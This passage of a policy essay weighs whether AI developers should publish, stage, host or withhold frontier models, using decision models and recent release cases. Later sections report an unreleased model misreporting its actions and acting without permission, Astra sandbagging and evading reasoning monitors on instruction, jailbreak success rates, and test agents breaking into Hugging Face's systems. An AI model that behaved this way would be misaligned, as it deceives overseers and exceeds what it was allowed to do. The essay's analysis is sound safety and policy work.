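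The **ability to absorb and apply** the knowledge depends on whether people read the research, how much else they need to use it, and whether they can turn defensive work into attacks. For example, someone could run fake articles through Grover's detector and publish only those that pass. Those articles would be harder to catch, at least until the detector had trained on many of them.

**Resources for finding solutions** means the number of extra people who will work on a defence once they know about the problem. Publication helps most when it reaches people with the skill and authority to change the vulnerable system.

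Whether a weakness can be fixed depends on how deeply it is built into the system. In 2003 a researcher showed that anyone with an ordinary key to one door in an office building could work out the master key to every door. The only simple remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant giving up their convenience.

**The difficulty of spreading a solution** can make a good defence worthless in practice. A website's owner can change its code for everyone at once, and automatic updates can patch millions of computers. Replacing locks takes a visit to every building. Changing social habits may be harder still. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals have exploited this by using a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers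 as fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reached this view when the main worries were fake text, voices and pictures, years before AI models could break into computers. Their reasoning implies that such models are closer to ordinary computer security, since software makers can often patch the flaws they find.

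### Who gains from ideas, code and weights

Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" is the group of people who can use a finding but could not have made it. Its lower limit depends on how hard the knowledge is to use, and its upper limit depends on how hard it is to find. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone able to apply it gains from publication. Publishing a ready-made exploit lets even people with very little skill use it.

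A single AI project can produce knowledge of several kinds, each useful to a different group:

- Ideas help the strongest rivals, who can turn a paper into a working model but had not thought of the method themselves.
- Code helps people who would struggle to write it from the paper alone. The Brown students, for example, reused most of Grover's code and settings.
- Weights help people who can run a model but can't pay to train it.

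GPT-2's weights originally saved an outsider about $50,000 in training costs, which many companies and some criminals could have afforded. A leading model's weights in 2026 save hundreds of millions of dollars, so those who could run the model but not afford to train it include nearly every criminal group and most governments. Their number falls again as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-2 now costs $20, which almost everyone capable of running it can afford.

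OpenAI published GPT-2's paper but withheld the larger weights. This did less to hold back well-resourced groups than weaker ones, though Solaiman and colleagues thought well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored hackers, were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers considering a risky publication should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They set aside the common defense that another group would soon publish the same thing, although they do take into account the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge themselves.

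Suppose ten groups have each built a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Any one group can argue that its own restraint achieves little, because there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish. But if all ten adopted a rule that cut each group's chance to 1%, the overall chance would fall to about 10%, a much larger reduction than any group could achieve alone.

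The GPT-2 episode supports this up to a point. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and none had published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face and the Grover team (Zellers and colleagues) also held back their largest models. Then the Brown students released theirs, giving as one reason that their replication was "not unique". Each release made the next one easier to defend, and the Grover team later released its largest model to everyone, explaining that this would do little harm because several other large models had since become public.

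However, the shared rule in the calculation works only if everyone follows it. If one of the ten groups is certain to publish, the chance of publication is 100% whatever the other nine do. Leaks can have the same effect. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, before the company had published them.

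So Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the right one for a conference or a group of companies drawing up a common policy, but it leaves something out for a single developer. Anthropic had no way to bind Chinese developers to a rule, so it could not reasonably have ignored the likelihood that they would publish models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. A fairer test would take publication by people outside any possible agreement as given, like discovery by attackers, and disregard only publication by those who might be persuaded to wait. Delaying even an unavoidable publication matters a great deal, because it gives defenders more time to patch.

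### Flaws, ciphers, germs and weights compared

The five factors give quite different answers for different kinds of dangerous knowledge. These entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| | Would attackers get it anyway? | Can they use it? | Who can work on a defence? | Does a defence exist? | How fast does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Quite often in popular software, less often elsewhere | Yes, especially with a ready-made exploit | The software's maker | Usually a patch | Days or weeks with automatic updates, never on some old machines |
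| Broken cipher | A few governments might | Depends on how much computing the attack takes | A small number of specialists | A new cipher, though not for messages already recorded | Years |
| Knowledge of how to make a pathogen | Few could discover it | Only with laboratory skill and materials | Vaccine makers and health agencies | For some diseases | Months or years |
| Weights of a model good at hacking | Probably within months, if another developer publishes | Yes, with rented processors and some skill | Software makers and security teams, with the same model | A patch for most flaws, but there are many flaws | As fast as people install each patch |
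| Weights of a model good at biology | Probably, if another developer publishes | Only with laboratory skill and materials | Vaccine makers, health agencies and DNA suppliers | Partial | Months or years |

The analogy with software flaws holds best in the first row and fairly well for a model that is good at hacking. In both cases, the maker of the vulnerable software can remove the weakness, and learning about an attack helps them do so. A cipher can also be replaced, but that takes far longer than a 90-day delay would allow.

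The argument that publishing helps defenders is weakest in biology. A recipe for a dangerous virus may help a vaccine maker, but some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote. Someone who learns how to make such a virus can use that knowledge whether or not anyone ever develops a vaccine. The argument is similarly weak for nuclear weapons because, as they observe, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

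The need for laboratory skill lowers the risk in both biological rows, but it does not affect whether anyone can repair the damage. A model that guides a novice through the laboratory work would make the skill less of an obstacle without making vaccines easier to develop. The weights of a general-purpose model also tend to contain several abilities, so a developer who has good reason to think that publishing the hacking ability will help defenders may be unable to publish it without the biological ability.

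### One flaw, or a source of flaws

Even for hacking, the analogy has a serious weakness. Disclosing a software flaw reveals one way into one product, and a patch makes that information harmless. But anyone who downloads a published model such as GLM-5.3 can use it to find flaws in almost any software, including programs that nobody has written yet, and no software maker can remove that ability with a patch.

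This also makes a partial defence less valuable. Suppose a hospital's software contains 50 flaws, each of which would let an attacker in, and an attacker using a good model has a 20% chance of finding any particular one. Without repairs, the attacker is almost certain to get in. If the hospital's suppliers fix 40 of the flaws, the attacker's chance is still $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. It drops to 20% only when one flaw is left. Fixing four-fifths of the flaws therefore makes the hospital very little safer, unless it also has other defences that limit what an intruder can do.

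Defenders can also use a model to find flaws, so a better comparison may be with the tools that security professionals use. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for weaknesses. Many people expected a wave of break-ins, but it did not come, and network administrators now use such scanners routinely. However, SATAN looked only for weaknesses that somebody had already described, so administrators knew in advance what to fix. They do not know this when a model finds new flaws and writes the exploits.

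The advantage then goes to whoever can use the same tool faster. A company that owns its code may well fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, but a hospital that has to wait for its suppliers' patches probably won't be protected in time, since an attacker can exploit a flaw on the day the model finds it. The source-of-flaws objection is strongest for organisations like the hospital, and it is a good argument for giving their suppliers access first.

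Z.ai gave its security partners only about two weeks in its staged release of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a far less dangerous model, took nine months. Two weeks is long enough to look for unexpected abilities, but maintainers took at least that long, on average, to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. When GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models of this kind would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

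By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Nathan Lambert made this point in a post summarised in the Donweb blog's *GLM-5.3*, and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. But it was too soon to tell whether the model had been used in such an attack, since victims often discover a break-in months later and seldom learn what software the intruder used.

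### The case for open frontier models

People who want even the most capable models to be open argue that a developer's safeguards are only one protection among many. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists others: banks can block suspicious payments, social networks can moderate posts, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials. The essay grants that open weights may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that governments should allow them by default and restrict them only on good evidence of a risk that no cheaper measure can reduce.

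Clark's verdict on GPT-2 gives some support to the demand for evidence, because forecasts alone had poorly predicted how soon and how badly people would be harmed. But the essay also claimed, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Eight months later Mythos Preview was building working attacks on major operating systems, so the claim is out of date for hacking, and the evidence the essay asked for exists.

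Wide access can strengthen defence in ways that a programme for selected partners cannot. Lambert has suggested that organisations could adapt open models nearly as capable as Mythos Preview to make their own software more secure. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but agree that the model can also help defenders. However, wide access does not make patches arrive faster, and their slow arrival is the main obstacle for the slowest organisations.

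The argument that open models prevent concentrations of power does not depend on these security calculations. If people need the best models for their work and only a few companies control them, those companies can set prices and rules for everyone else. *AI Frontiers* calls this "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies have to rent the tools they need. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing such a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Shevlane and Dafoe leave benefits of this kind out of their framework, so someone could accept their view of the security risks and still favour publication.

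Open weights spread the ability to use a model more than the ability to build one. By August 2025, developers had shared about 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, but none of them could make Meta release its next model. Meta had by then delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep its most advanced future models closed. *AI Frontiers* accepts that only a few well-funded companies may be able to afford frontier models, and that those companies may stop giving their models away. If they stopped, people who already had the weights would keep them, but would fall behind as closed models improved.

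Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel take a middle position in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They accept that copies spread and that people remove the safeguards. They want developers to keep improving those safeguards, but also want protection that does not depend on them, such as tighter security at power plants and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that refuses to make part of a dangerous virus stops the customer whether the instructions came from an open model, a jailbroken hosted one or a textbook. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because a customer turned away by one can try another.

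## Deciding whether to withhold, stage or publish

A developer has to decide whether to withhold, stage or publish a new model before anyone knows how soon rivals will match it or how well defenders will cope. The developer can use arithmetic to work out which of these unknowns matter most, but not to settle the decision.

### A simple decision model

Suppose a company has built a model that is good at finding software flaws. Once the weights are public, honest users gain 10 arbitrary units of benefit a month. Criminals use the weights to do 14 units of harm a month until defences are ready, and 4 a month after that. The company has warned defenders, who need five months from today to prepare, whether or not it publishes.

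If the company publishes today, the public has a net loss of 4 a month for the five months until the defences are ready, or 20 in total, and then gains 6 a month. Waiting for the defences avoids that loss and leaves the later gain unchanged.

But if a rival publishes an equally good model after two months, criminals will use that one. Waiting then avoids only the loss of 8 in the first two months, and the public loses the other 12 whatever the company does.

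If $b$ is the monthly benefit, $h$ the monthly harm before defences are ready, $L$ the number of months until a rival publishes and $D$ the number until defences are ready, waiting avoids a loss of

$$(h-b)\times\min(L,D).$$

| Months until a rival publishes | Months until defences are ready | Loss avoided by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 |
| 7 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 24 | 28 |
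| No rival | 5 | 20 |
| No rival | Never | 4 for every month of waiting |

The table counts only the loss that waiting avoids, so it shows almost no benefit from faster defence against a quick rival. If the rival publishes after two months and defences take 24 months, the public loses a further 88 that waiting can't prevent. Getting the defences ready in five months would reduce that to 12. Each month cut from the defence time prevents as much loss as an extra month's lead, and a company usually has more influence over defenders than over its rivals.

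If no defence is possible, harm stays at 14 and a company without rivals should never publish. If a rival is seven months behind, withholding the system avoids a loss of 28, but after those seven months the harm occurs anyway.

Publishing at once is better if the benefit exceeds the harm from the start, which is probably true of most models. It can also be better than complete secrecy if defenders can't begin without the model itself. Then, if the company tells nobody and a rival publishes after two months, the five bad months start two months later. Over the first year the public ends up 12 worse off than if the company had published at once, because it gets two fewer good months. Giving the model to defenders alone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids this.

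Hosted access often does even better. Suppose it delivers 8 of the 10 in monthly benefits, and its safeguards let through 3 of the 14 in monthly harm. The public then gains 25 over the first five months. If a rival publishes weights after two months, the total falls to −2, compared with −12 for withholding and −20 for publishing. On these figures, hosted access beats withholding as long as the safeguards stop more than 6 of the 14.

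Real developers have to guess most of these numbers. The lag is the least uncertain, at about five to seven months for hacking in 2026. The defence time is weeks for a browser, but some hospital equipment is never secured, so the same decision can be right for one group of potential victims and wrong for another. Nobody has measured the monthly harm from any published model.

### Waiting to find out more

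In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. An owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it next year, but can't restore it after building on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, as long as waiting brings new information.

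Suppose publishing a model's weights is equally likely to do good worth 60 or harm worth 50. Publishing immediately is then worth 5 on average. But if three months of testing would show which outcome to expect, the company could wait and publish only if the results were good. If the delay reduced the benefit from 60 to 54, waiting would be worth half of 54, or 27, on average.

If the tests show nothing and the company publishes anyway, waiting was a mistake, because the average falls to 2. It also falls to 2 if a rival publishes an equally capable model after the three months, since the company can no longer prevent the harm. Option value is therefore a strong reason for a leading developer to wait, but a weak one for a developer whose model resembles several that people can already download.

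OpenAI faced this choice in July 2025, when it was about to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Sam Altman postponed the release for the second time in four weeks. The company wanted more time to test high-risk areas and knew it could not retract the weights. It published the model, gpt-oss, in August.

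Some problems appear only when large numbers of people use a model, so a developer can't find every problem by testing in private. A hosted release can reveal these problems while leaving the developer free to withdraw the model, as the June 2026 recall showed.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Both calculations assume that the company's estimates are right on average. Even if they are, a problem arises when many developers can make the same decision separately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in their 2016 paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

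Suppose ten developers each have the same kind of model, and publishing it would do net harm of 10 units. Each makes an honest, independent estimate of the net benefit, with a standard deviation of 10, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Any one developer has a 16% chance of publishing, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%, even though nobody is reckless and the estimates are correct on average.

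The paper recommends that people in this position defer to the group, for example by voting or by following the average opinion. If the ten developers averaged their estimates and all acted on the result, the chance of publication would fall below 0.1%, but only if they made different mistakes. If they all relied on the same safety test and it missed the danger, the average would be little better than a single estimate.

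A developer can apply some of this without a vote by asking why others with similar models have not published them. Those developers may have noticed a danger, or they may just want to keep charging for access. The bias reverses when any one party can block a release, because the most pessimistic party then decides and useful models stay unreleased.

AI developers have no such way of deferring to one another. According to *Beyond the Binary*, one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. This is sensible for one release, but they warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first.

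### The range of options

| Option | Best case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone can study, adapt and keep the model, including defenders whom no company would have chosen | Nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards |
| Hosted access with safeguards | The public gets most of the benefit, and the developer can change or stop the service | Some attackers get past the safeguards, which also block honest work |
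| Trusted users only | Defenders can prepare before attackers have the model | The developer chooses who benefits, and may overlook small organisations |
| Internal use only | Outsiders can't misuse the model, and the developer can still share its results | The model may do damage during testing or use, and few outsiders can check |
| Not training | There is no model to steal, leak or lose control of | Rivals may carry on, and the public goes without the benefits |

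Tse and colleagues would decide whether and how to release a model by assessing the risk that remains after safety measures, including the risk from versions that other people modify. They would publish the weights if that risk is broadly acceptable. If it is tolerable only with further precautions, they suggest staged release, hosted access or downloads for approved users. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as a serious ability to help with biological attacks.

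Developers currently decide whether to withhold, stage or publish their own products. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide who may use which models. That would reduce the conflict of interest, though an institute would need access to unreleased models and enough staff to test them.

### An estimate of deaths from open weights

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates that publishing the weights of a model able to help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year. The essay appeared after Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

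The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is an average over many possible futures, and in most of them there would be no attack on that scale in a given year. Most of the expected deaths come from a small extra chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author takes to have killed about 30 million people. An extra chance of 0.1% a year would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and the author thinks the true chance is somewhat higher. For pandemics of that size alone to account for 100,000 deaths, the extra chance would have to be about 0.33% a year. The author also worries about less predictable effects, such as one widely reported attack inspiring others.

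The estimate compares publication with a world where nobody publishes such a model and hosted models have good safeguards. If a rival publishes anyway, one company's restraint saves far fewer lives. The figure also depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people want to cause a pandemic. A reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging methods. The author agreed that this reduces the risk, but thought a few attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low.

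Valued at $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that publishing the model's weights instead of selling access to it would add that much to the world economy.

Even so, the author thinks that publishing such a model would probably do more good than harm, because it could help reduce larger risks later. The essay puts the chance that AI takes control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from this and other AI risks at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let independent researchers retrain models and examine their internals, which may help them find ways to control more powerful systems. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

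Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. A year of open weights would therefore prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. The argument is weaker than this low threshold makes it look, because nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction. The author accepts that open weights may also help more groups build powerful AI, which would increase the later risk. One reader found little sign that safety researchers were using DeepSeek's largest models, and thought they could get most of the benefit from smaller ones. The author replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion weights and would increasingly use larger ones.

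Someone who accepts the same estimate of deaths but thinks the risk of a takeover is much lower, or that open weights increase it, should reach the opposite conclusion. The author is cautious too, calling publication "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and recommends campaigning neither for nor against it. The essay also says that a company publishing such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

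The author would probably oppose publishing models that could make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Models that greatly speed up the design of new bioweapons would probably also be too dangerous to publish. For less capable models, the essay recommends removing virology from the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third. Much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk.

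### Astra

OpenAI combined hosted access with a trusted-user programme when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model the company had rated "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test of its ability to exploit known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, it also found and exploited two new ones.

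OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It first released the model to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to these abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme.

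Hosted access made this division possible, since published weights would have included the hacking abilities.

The division is only as effective as the safeguards between the two groups. When OpenAI tested attempts to jailbreak Astra into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model stricter with users it considers risky, so someone who keeps trying may not get ten attempts.

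A company also loses customers when its safeguards interrupt legitimate work. On the day OpenAI announced Astra's restrictions, Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos that intervened less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that questions about medicine or biology would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions related to hacking. Customers had complained about refusals, and both companies were preparing to go public. These figures don't show whether Anthropic only removed false alarms or also let dangerous requests through more often.

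### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less truthful with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

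By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI avoided all the harm that the model's own misbehavior would have caused, however soon a rival would release an equal model. Withholding does less to prevent hacking once a rival publishes a model that is good at it, because criminals no longer need OpenAI's. But if GPT-6.1 Astra were released and deleted a customer's files and lied about it, a rival's better-behaved model would not prevent that.

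OpenAI also gave up less than the decision model assumes. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the improvement over it, and OpenAI could apply what it had learned to the next model. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A developer can make such a decision only if it notices the bad behaviour, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of trouble. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. In other tests, Astra followed safety restrictions more reliably than Sol, and OpenAI had mostly seen it evade monitoring when told to.

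### Keeping the most capable models inside the company

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

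The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of staff agree. But OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier suggests that such doubts went beyond a few pessimists.

One proposal is for the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell what the models produce, such as products for science, mathematics or business. They have already shared some results this way, including the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. Customers would get some of the benefits, and criminals could not ask the models for help.

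An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It had already delayed training one recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

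An incident in summer 2026 supports Anthropic's point. While OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved and that another model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key role even though OpenAI had not released it to the public.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. In this respect, the internal test was less safe than a release would have been. Developers often test models without safeguards because they need to know the most a model can do, but that makes sense only if the model can't reach the internet.

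An internal-only policy deals well with misuse by customers but leaves most other dangers in place, even if the model is well contained. Thieves may copy the model's weights, or the company's own staff may misuse it. If the company uses it to build the next model, the company's lead over everyone else may grow while outsiders know less about what it has. Independent researchers and most governments would have little chance to find faults or prepare defences. An internal-only policy therefore needs outside inspection more than an ordinary release does.

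### Not training, and rules for everyone

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI used the time to isolate its test systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It paused its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28.

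A pause like this gives a company time to fix problems it already knows how to fix. It helps less with problems that nobody can solve yet, some of which researchers may need more capable models to study. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to present structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The decision to continue would then depend on that evidence, with no fixed restart date.

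Rivals may continue in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI had anticipated this kind of pressure in its April 2025 safety framework, which said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Such a clause is understandable for one company, but if every developer adopted it, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

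A shared rule that makes companies wait can prevent more harm than one company waiting alone, but it also does more damage if the AI system is safer than it looks. In the decision model, a company that waits alone avoids a loss of 8 if its rival publishes after two months. If both have to wait until defences are ready, they avoid a loss of 20. But if the early harm were really 8 a month, five months of waiting by everyone would leave the public 10 worse off, with no rival to supply the benefits.

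In November OpenAI proposed rules of this kind for training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a level of ability that none will exceed until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would judge the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score means better prediction.

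Davidmanheim objects that the companies' scores are not comparable. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and the smaller pieces are easier to predict. A limit based on perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Measuring prediction per character of text would largely remove this difference. Harder problems would be verifying that every company reports its scores honestly and persuading developers in other countries to join. Farrell (2026) reported in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the frontier to advance at a controlled pace and wants China to cooperate.

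### Announcing a capability while withholding the model

A developer that withholds a model still has to decide whether to disclose what the model can do. On August 7, nearly four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model, as Axios first reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in April, and the two companies' December statement on cryptography disclosed even less.

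Announcing a model without releasing it encourages defenders to prepare, but it also encourages rivals to hurry. Suppose that without an announcement, a rival would publish an equal model in six months and defences would be ready in eight. The public would be exposed for two months and, at 4 a month, lose 8. If an announcement brings the defences forward to five months and the rival to four, the exposure falls to one month and the loss to 4. But if it brings the rival forward to two months, the exposure rises to three months and the loss to 12. As long as the rival still publishes before the defences are ready, an announcement helps only if it speeds up defenders by more months than it speeds up the rival.

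By this test, OpenAI had a good case for its August announcement. Rivals already knew from Mythos Preview that a model could find and exploit serious flaws, so they learned little that would speed up their work. The first announcement of a new kind of ability helps rivals more, and it helps defenders little if they don't know what to protect.

Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by warning defenders privately, as in coordinated disclosure, but that can't prepare every hospital and water company for a general increase in attacks.

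A public warning also has to be believable. Calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to impress investors. Test scores and real flaws are more convincing than a company's description of its model, but the details that would convince a sceptic can help an attacker. OpenAI published Astra's test results and outlined the attacks, but reported the two new V8 flaws privately to the people who could fix them.
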